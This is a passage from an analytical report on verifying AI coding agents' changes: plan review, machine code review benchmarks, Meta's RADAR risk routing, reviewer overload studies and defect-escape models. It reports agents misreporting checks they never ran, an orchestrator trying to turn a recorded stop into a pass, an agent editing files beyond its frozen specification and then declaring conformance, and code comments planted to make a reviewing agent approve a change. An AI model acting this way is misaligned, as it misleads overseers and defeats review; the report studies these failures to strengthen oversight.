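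The main objection to reading everything is the volume of code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the average size of a change by a person at Meta, in significant lines of code, grew by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. These figures suggest about three times as much code per developer (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes that received a review within 24 hours fell. Under that pressure, people who are required to read every change may just approve them all without reading them.

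Developers who read code carefully don't always supervise their agents carefully either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who said they carefully checked all or most of their agents' code often let some kind of agent action through with little scrutiny.

The concern about understanding is harder to answer because plan review preserves knowledge of what the system should do and why, but not of how the code does it. A team could keep some knowledge of how the code works by having someone read a few randomly chosen merged changes each week and explain them to the others. This would also help the team estimate how often unread code contains faults.

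### The case for machine review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should take over most code review. It draws on earlier studies and presents no new data. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and research at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep logic errors. Monperrus argues that agents can do this work more cheaply and can consult the whole project, while a person usually reads only the diff.

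He is most critical of having agents write code that people must approve. He predicts that reviewers will approve plausible code that passes its tests, and that their queue will grow as agents get faster. For most changes, he would replace human approval with an agent's sign-off, supported by test coverage, security scans, style reports and a record of the agent's reasoning. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. In his conclusion, he adds changes that depend on requirements no agent has access to.

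That last exception can apply even to changes that look routine. In Fault B, the export looked like a routine feature, but it was missing the rule that customers may export only their own invoices. If nobody has written such a rule down, nothing in the change shows that it depends on one. Someone therefore has to consider the purpose of every new feature, but they can do this in plan review without reading the code.

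To address the objection that a single agent might miss a defect, Monperrus would require several independent agents to agree. To address the objection that a model tends to overlook the same kinds of vulnerabilities it writes, he would use a reviewer that specialises in security. He concedes that nobody has fully solved the problem of hidden instructions, such as a code comment written to make the reviewing agent approve the change.

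He replies that people should settle architecture in design documents and dedicated reviews, because reviewers of diffs rarely consider it anyway. This is a good argument for plan review, but it doesn't help when the agent's code departs from a sound design. He would also move ethical scrutiny to requirements writing and to monitoring after release. Monitoring is a poor safeguard against a leak because it detects the leak only after customers have been affected.

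He would have agents write explanations when a change merges, to replace the knowledge that people gain from review. He admits that teams would lose informal conversations in which people pass on unwritten knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead. On-demand explanations help someone who knows what to ask, but a person who has never read the code has little to check them against.

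### How well do agents review code?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* In a "lights-off" software factory, AI systems write and review the code with little or no human supervision. They collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Reviewers had found half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards.

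Each agent received the project, the diff and the description, but wasn't told there was a bug to find. It ranked its findings by severity, and three language models judged whether any of the top five matched the known bug.

| Reviewer | Bugs that people found before the merge | Bugs that people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
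| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, five reviews combined | 70.4% | 53.6% |

Averaged over both groups, the highest share of bugs found rose from 47.7% with the February 2026 models to 71.9% with the July models. Arguments against machine review that depend on current error rates could soon be out of date. Still, the best agent missed more than a quarter of the bugs. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, and it can't include bugs that nobody has found.

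The results only modestly support Monperrus's idea of using several agents. Combining five reviews added less than five percentage points in each group and cost more than five times as much. Combining three reviews from different models did no better than combining three from one model. The agents pooled their findings instead of voting on whether to approve, so this isn't an exact test of his proposal. But the results give little reason to expect different models to catch what the others miss.

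The agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 more tasks from two private repositories at a large company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowledge of the wider project or evidence from running the program. Agents also did worse on larger changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of work, such as source code, tests and settings.

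In the runs that Yang and colleagues examined for causes of failure, the agent opened the faulty file 95.6% of the time but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time. Agents spent most of their steps reading and searching, and rarely ran the code.

In some cases, what the author wrote misled the models. One pull request to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, contained a faulty condition. The author had stated the condition's intended behavior in a code comment and in the pull request's description, and every model accepted the condition as correct. In a task from Elasticsearch, a search engine, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

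A declared plan could mislead a reviewing agent in the same way. If the plan says "customers can export only their own invoices", the agent may assume the code enforces that rule. It would be safer to have the agent describe what the diff does before it sees the plan, and then compare that description with the plan.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports unattended merging only for narrow changes with minor consequences. For other changes, they want an accountable person to make the final decision and the review agent to widen the search for bugs.

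### A change across 189 files that nobody read

Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, reports a much bolder experiment. He develops a coding agent, a program of about 718,000 lines that runs inside a code editor. Closing the agent's panel used to stop the agent. He wanted it to keep working, and the panel to reconnect when reopened without losing or repeating any text. Much of the program relied on the panel staying open, and no existing test defined the new behaviour.

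The agent did the work in stages:

1. It wrote a specification, which Abenhaïm skimmed.
2. In 14 separate sessions, it compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. The planned scope grew from 110 files to 160. The last session found nothing, so Abenhaïm froze the specification.
3. It wrote the code, and then corrected the errors that the compiler and unit tests reported.
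4. In 17 further sessions, it compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped after two sessions in a row found nothing.

The audits therefore led to about 201 corrections before he ran the program. He observed no bugs on the first run or in roughly thirty later sessions, and the existing unit tests showed no regressions. The whole operation took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

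The result is impressive if it holds up, but it is weak evidence that people can stop reading code. Abenhaïm's only detailed definition of correct behaviour was the agent's specification. If the specification was wrong about what should happen when a user closes the panel at an awkward moment, all 17 audits would have confirmed the mistake. Faults that depend on timing can also stay hidden for a long time. Even if the thirty sessions were a fair sample of normal use, a bug that appears in almost 10% of sessions could have been absent from all of them.

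Two clean audits are also less reassuring than they seem, because the number of corrections didn't fall steadily towards zero and the same agent performed every audit. There were two corrections in the fifth verification session, 13 in the eighth, ten in the fifteenth, and none in the next two.

The final change touched 189 files, at least 29 more than the frozen specification listed. Abenhaïm explains that the agent touched additional files while implementing and verifying the change. At the end of the process, the agent concluded that the code matched the specification, even though it had changed files that the specification didn't list. A conformance check would have blocked those edits until somebody approved an amendment.

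Abenhaïm describes one case without a comparison, his company distributes the agent, and the code is private. He acknowledges most of these limits. He has published the specification and more than 1,500 pages of session logs, and anyone can download the program and try the new behaviour. An independent trial on public code would be much more informative.

### Routing changes by risk at Meta

Half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed required extra human review for high-risk changes. Doing this consistently requires a way to identify those changes. Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), looks for changes safe enough to merge without a person reading them and sends the rest to human reviewers. A similar system could select the changes that need a person to read the code as well as review the plan, though RADAR itself doesn't compare changes with a declared plan.

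**Eligibility** depends on where the change came from.

| Source | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| A program that applies a fixed rewrite | people have vetted the rewrite, so individual changes skip the risk score and model review |
| A language model that performs a rewrite | every change goes through the risk score and model review |
| An agent following a runbook, a prepared prompt for one type of task | over 60 days, the runbook caused no production incidents and had few reverts or rejections |
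| A person | the author has an eligible role and belongs to a team with staff on call |

Runbooks also have daily limits, and Meta permanently blocks some that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. Whatever the source of a change, RADAR normally excludes open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting law, and code that requires additional reviews.

**Content checks** follow for changes by people. RADAR looks for forbidden phrases in the code and for files whose names match a blocklist.

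**The Diff Risk Score** is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. A threshold of P20 admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores. The usual thresholds are P50 for trusted runbooks, P20 for other automated sources and P5 for changes written by people. Each part of the company can set its own thresholds, and one has in effect switched off the score for automated changes and relies on model review.

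In **model review**, a language model reads the code and sorts each edit into categories such as removing unused code, changing formatting or introducing a security risk. RADAR accepts the change only if every edit falls into a safe category and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Added tests count as safe, which seems lenient because a wrong test can enforce faulty behavior.

Human review can then be deferred or waived. If an automated change passes, it merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. If a person's change passes, the author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If it passes a stricter set of checks, it can skip that later review too, though the author can always choose to wait for a person to review it before merging.

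A new feature like the invoice export would probably go to a human reviewer, because it changes who can see customers' data and is neither a fixed rewrite nor a routine cleanup.

Adams and colleagues report these outcomes:

| Measure | Result | How they obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 535,290 changes reviewed, 331,720 merged | Meta's operating records |
| Reverts (changes that somebody later undid) | one third of the rate for other changes | comparison with changes that RADAR didn't review |
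| Production incidents | one fiftieth of the rate for other changes | the same comparison |
| Approval rate | 60.31% after Meta relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50 | a figure from after the change, with no earlier rate |
| Median time until a change closed | "over 330%" lower | comparison with human-reviewed changes, without random assignment |
| Median review time | 35% lower | the same comparison |

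The 330% figure can't be right as written, since a duration can't fall by more than 100%. If it means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, RADAR's changes took about 77% less time, but Adams and colleagues don't explain the number.

The low incident rate is also hard to interpret, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause incidents in the first place. The paper gives an example of how the score might perform, in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% then contain the remaining 40%, which gives the following ratio of incident rates:

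$$
\frac{0.40 / 0.90}{0.60 / 0.10} \approx \frac{1}{13.5}
$$

So sorting alone could produce a large difference even if every change received the same review. Adams and colleagues also calculate their rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including some it didn't merge, and a change that never merges can't cause an incident.

RADAR reports in a footnote that experts examined every incident. The wording is unclear, but they seem to have judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of the incidents. That would be useful evidence, although the experts made the judgement after the fact. A better test would send a random sample of eligible changes to human readers and count the serious faults they find. Without such a test, RADAR shows that a large company can merge many routine changes this way with few recorded incidents, but not what human reviewers would have caught.

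### When the plan's author is the problem

Risk depends on how much harm a fault could do and on how far the reviewer can rely on the plan. The plan is least reliable when its author may be wrong about its own work or may misrepresent it. An agent might honestly report that its code checks who owns each invoice when the code compares the wrong two numbers. It might also report a check that it never ran. Abdo and Brom's orchestrator even tried to change a recorded stop into a pass.

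In each case, the plan, the code comments, the tests and the final summary may all contain the same false statement. Suppose three checks each have a 20% chance of missing a fault. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they all rely on the agent's account, they may fail together, which would keep the chance near 20%, and another check based on that account would hardly lower it.

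High-risk changes therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. A person can read the relevant code, write a test from the original request, or try the finished feature using cases that the agent didn't choose. They don't necessarily have to read the entire diff. For the invoice system, a team might divide the work like this:

| Change | Possible harm | Evidence beyond the plan |
|---|---|---|
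| correct a typo in docs/api.md | almost none | none |
| rename a column in the CSV file | customers' software rejects the file until somebody fixes it | open the file in that software |
| choose which invoices a customer may export | a leak that nobody can undo | a person reads those lines and writes a test with two customers |
| edit auth/session.py | somebody enters another customer's account | an engineer who knows the login code reads the whole edit |
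| permanently delete old invoices | lost records | a person reads the deletion code and tests it on a copy of the data |

The agent shouldn't decide which row applies. A program can route changes using facts from the diff, such as the files it touches, its size, and whether it changes the database. The person reviewing the plan can then move a change to a stricter category. The program can't detect every risk, since a leak can start in a file that nobody has marked as sensitive.

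### When a model screens changes first

In another arrangement, a model reviews changes first, and human reviewers work from its output rather than examining every change independently. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI laboratory that uses coding agents and reviews their changes this way.

The laboratory is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues assembled from AI developers' public documents, legislation, research and their own assumptions. They warn against reading it as a description of any particular company. Their paper can therefore identify weaknesses in such a design, but it can't show that a real laboratory has them.

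One of those weaknesses applies directly to plans. Because the agent's explanation arrives with its code, the reviewer may look for signs that the explanation is true instead of judging the code independently. The researchers call this "rationale-anchored review" and argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time is vulnerable to it. They derived the pattern from their model of the laboratory and haven't confirmed it in practice.

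The screening model's findings can also influence human reviewers. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but did not find additional serious problems or save time.

The bug benchmark shows what people could lose by relying on the screen. If they looked only at the top findings of the best agent, they could catch at most 71.9% of the known bugs. Combining that agent's findings with those of the original human reviewers gives 82.1%. The reviewers had found half of the bugs, and the agent found 64.2% of the rest:

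$$
0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.642 \approx 0.821
$$

The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs from before and after the merge, so the 50% isn't a general measure of human skill. But the extra bugs came from people whose attention the agent hadn't directed. For high-risk code, the person should read the relevant lines and note any concerns before opening the agent's explanation and the model's review.

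## Does the split save effort, and which defects still get through?

Two-stage verification should let reviewers spend less time on each change without letting more faults reach users. Nobody seems to have tested either claim directly. There is good evidence that coding agents have overloaded reviewers, and some evidence about the kinds of faults that get past automated checks.

### The load on reviewers

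A working paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University covers the most companies. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, they analysed 300 million work events, such as commits and pull requests, from over 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) explains that they compared each company before and after it adopted AI tools. Lasting differences between companies therefore can't account for the results.

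After companies adopted agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, and the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. Yet the rate at which companies completed tasks and major features didn't change significantly, and neither did the size or complexity of those tasks.

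A pull request spends much of those ten days waiting, so the delay doesn't show that reviewers worked 49% more. Comments are a slightly better guide. Comments per pull request rose by 35% and the number of pull requests by 23%, so total comments rose by about 66%. But AI tools left 23.3% of review comments as of March 2026. If they had left none before, people wrote only about 27% more comments, and the share of employees who reviewed code had grown by 14%. This rough estimate suggests that human work grew much less than the delay.

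The delay may also be recent. Jellyfish, which supplied the data and sells software for measuring engineering work, described an earlier version of the study of 500 companies. That version also found no significant increase in finished features, but Jellyfish wrote that pull requests in its own data were moving faster.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that much of the gain from AI disappears between writing code and releasing software. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that a 10% fall in the price of AI work relative to human work raises its relative use by only about 2.5%. Releasing the additional code therefore still requires human work. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not increase.

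*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits, and 451 of the 564 developers in the main analysis adopted them.

| Measure | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
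|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Combined with the shares in the table, this means that pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, and those without one roughly quadrupled. Reviewers as a group hadn't cut back on commenting, but they couldn't keep up with the extra code. Some may have read a change carefully and had nothing to add, but the median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month while approving twice as many changes without comment.

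Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The share of reverts didn't rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects and maintenance problems don't lead to a revert.

Without plan review, reviewers at a company like this one would often approve changes without comment, so the split could be an improvement even if it catches fewer defects than careful code reading. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, as Meta does with RADAR.

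People are reviewing code less closely at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers projects from 224 organisations, found that human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen for all pull requests, with or without traceable use of AI. The figure includes only pull requests that a person reviewed, so a reviewed change can still get less attention than before.

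Many teams have responded by giving reviewers AI tools. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where most of the researchers work. Of the respondents, 78% said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But those who used it reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews, probably because overloaded reviewers have more reason to use the tools.

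The survey has a low response rate (9%) and measures how hard people find their work, not how many hours they spend on it. A tool can shorten each review while the reviewer's queue still grows. More respondents said that subtly incorrect code had become more common since AI-assisted authoring began (40%) than said it had become less common (26%).

None of these studies compares two-stage verification with ordinary review. The companies had automated tests and AI reviewers, but the studies don't report whether anyone checked changes against a declared plan.

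### What the split costs

An agent can write a plan in seconds, but somebody still has to check that it is right. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a change arrives without a rationale, validation or an owner. A declared plan moves some of this work back to the change's author, but only if the author has read and understood the plan.

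The survey by Newman and colleagues suggests that authors often don't understand the changes they submit. 47% of respondents saw missing context in pull request descriptions less often, and 20% saw it more often. But 49% said they more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, while 26% said they met them less often. AI may be producing better descriptions for people who understand less of what they submit.

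Plans also need maintenance. Interviewees noticed that AI-generated documents become outdated as the code changes. If a reviewer asks for the invoice export to include refunds, the agent has to update the plan and its tests as well as export/csv.py, and a person has to read the amendment. Meanwhile, the agent may have to stop, or continue and risk having to undo its work.

False alarms take time too. In the workflow Abdo and Brom studied, 11 of 247 conformance checks raised an alarm, but only one alarm came from an agent exceeding its task. At those rates, a team that runs 100 checks a week would investigate four or five alarms a week and find a real violation about once every two and a half weeks. Blocking checks can take even more time, because a single undeclared edit can end the whole run, as often happened in Nikolaev's follow-up.

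Every revision also requires another run of the automated stage. One developer told Newman and colleagues that producing five pull requests a day was possible, but that handling feedback, restarting builds and looking after the pull requests slowed the work. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, similarly named verification, code review and security as her team's new bottlenecks and singled out continuous integration, according to an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly.

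A simple comparison shows when the split saves reviewers time. Let *c* be the minutes a person needs to read the whole diff, and *w* the minutes for reviewing the plan and the result. Let *f* be the average number of alarms and amendments per change, *t* the minutes each one takes, and *q* the share of changes that somebody still reads in full. The split saves time if:

$$
w + ft + qc < c
$$

As an invented example, suppose reading the diff takes 60 minutes, reviewing the plan and the result takes 25, and a quarter of changes still need a full reading. If 40% of changes cause an alarm or amendment that takes 20 minutes to handle, the average change takes 25 minutes for the review, 8 for alarms and amendments, and 15 for full readings. That is 48 minutes, a saving of 12. With one alarm or amendment per change, the average is 25 + 20 + 15 = 60 minutes, which saves nothing. These figures leave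 out the time and money needed to build the checks and run the agents.

Whether the split saves time also depends on how reviewers work now. If they glance at a diff for five minutes and approve it, switching to a 25-minute review of the plan and the result will give the team better review but take longer.

### A simple model of escaped defects

To estimate how many defects get through, we can sort them by the step that has to catch them. Let *d* be the number of departures from the plan, such as Fault A, the undeclared edit to auth/session.py. Let *p* be the number of errors in the plan, such as Fault B, the missing rule about whose invoices a customer may export. Let *u* be the number of errors that neither the plan nor the tests cover, such as Fault C, the rounding error.

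Conformance checks catch a share *a* of the departures, plan review catches a share *h* of the plan errors, and outcome review or code reading catches a share *r* of the silent errors. The number that escapes is:

$$
\text{escaped defects} = d(1-a) + p(1-h) + u(1-r)
$$

Suppose a batch of changes contains ten defects of each kind. This number and the rates in the table are illustrative, not estimates from any study.

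| Case | *a* | *h* | *r* | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries the result or reads the code | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 5 + 10 = 15.5 |
| Better conformance checks | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 + 5 + 10 = 15.1 |
| Some outcome review or code reading | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 + 5 + 6 = 11.5 |

In this example, conformance checks that catch 95% of departures reduce the number of escaped defects from 25 without them (*a* = 0) to 15.5. A perfect check could remove only another half a defect. Plan review could remove up to five of the remaining defects, and outcome review or code reading up to ten. A team with a good conformance check should therefore spend its next hour testing the export with awkward invoices.

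In the first row, the split catches 48% of the 30 defects; in the last row, it catches 62%. Without a direct comparison, we can't tell whether ordinary code review would catch more.

A value of 0.95 for *a* is also optimistic unless the plan is precise. A program that compares lists of files will find nearly every undeclared file, but it won't detect that the agent wrote a new calculation after planning to reuse the old one. If half of the departures are like this and no test exposes them, *a* can't exceed 0.5, and at least 20 defects get through in the first case.

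Silent errors, in which a program returns a wrong value, seem to be common in code that appears to work. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, compared agents with chatbots on programs for statistical analysis in economics. The agents eliminated almost all "loud" failures, in which a program doesn't run or doesn't return every result, but only about half of the silent ones. Most of the remaining failures were therefore silent.

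Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran the code from 30 changes that agents had made to speed up software and that maintainers had merged. Eighteen changes met the researchers' criterion for delivering the claimed improvement, three fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Some of those differences may be harmless, but someone who approves a speed improvement doesn't normally expect different results.

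Better acceptance tests can help the automated stage catch errors it would otherwise miss. In Qi and colleagues' larger collection of 1,262 performance issues, only 11% of the agents' fixes included a performance test or benchmark. If a plan calls for a faster invoice export, a timed test can show whether the agent's change made it faster.

The model counts every defect equally, although a leaked invoice does far more harm than an amount that is wrong by a cent. Teams can allow for this by multiplying each term by the average harm of that kind of defect. The numbers are also likely to differ between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied public pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. It found that maintainers reverted changes by OpenAI Codex about half as often as changes by people, but that quality differed between vendors.

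### How the stages affect one another

The formula also treats *a*, *h* and *r* as independent, but in practice a mistake or habit in one stage can change what the others catch.

An agent that misreads the request may repeat the mistake in the plan, the code and the tests. If the plan wrongly lets an accountant download any customer's invoices, and the code and tests match it, only a person who knows the company's rules can catch the error.

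Human reviews can fail together too. A person trying out the result has a second chance to notice an error that plan review missed, which the formula ignores. If plan review catches half of ten plan errors, and outcome review independently catches 40% of the rest, three escape:

$$
10 \times (1 - 0.5) \times (1 - 0.4) = 3
$$

The errors that survive plan review are probably the hard ones. A reviewer who uses the plan as a list of things to try will again miss anything the plan omits. Suppose plan review catches five of ten errors, and outcome review would catch 70% of those five but only 10% of the five that plan review missed. Outcome review would still catch 40% of all ten on average, but 4.5 errors would escape both reviews, instead of the three that would escape if it caught 40% of the missed errors too. To estimate the benefit of a second review, a team needs to know how often that review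 catches errors the first one missed, which its average success rate doesn't show.

A passing automated check can also make reviewers less careful. In the illustrative model, raising *a* from 0.95 to 0.99 prevents 0.4 defects. But if the better check makes reviewers trust the plan more, *h* may fall. A fall from 0.5 to 0.46 lets through 0.4 more plan errors, which cancels the gain. If *h* falls further, more defects get through than before the check was improved.

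Workload can have the same effect. Suppose reviewers have time to study only half of the plans and approve the rest unread. If they catch half of the errors in the plans they study, *h* for the whole batch is 0.25. In the first case, this raises the number of escaped defects from 15.5 to 18, even though the agents and the checks are no worse. This could easily happen, since reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied responded to a rise in pull requests mainly with silent approvals.

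The timing of the plan matters as well. An agent that writes its plan after the code can list an unwanted edit as if it had always intended to make it, which turns a departure into a plan error. If this happens to five of the ten departures in the first case, the number of escaped defects rises:

$$
5 \times 0.05 + 15 \times 0.5 + 10 = 17.75
$$

The code contains the same 30 defects as before, but catching them now depends more on a tired person spotting them in a plan. An automatic comparison would have found nearly all of the defects that now rely on that person.

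Work done in one stage can also help people find defects in another. A reviewer who asked during plan review whether accountants may download their clients' invoices will probably try it in the finished export. An alarm about auth/session.py can prompt someone to read the login code, where they may find an unrelated fault. Having someone who didn't review the plan try the result also helps, since they are less likely to miss what the plan reviewer missed.
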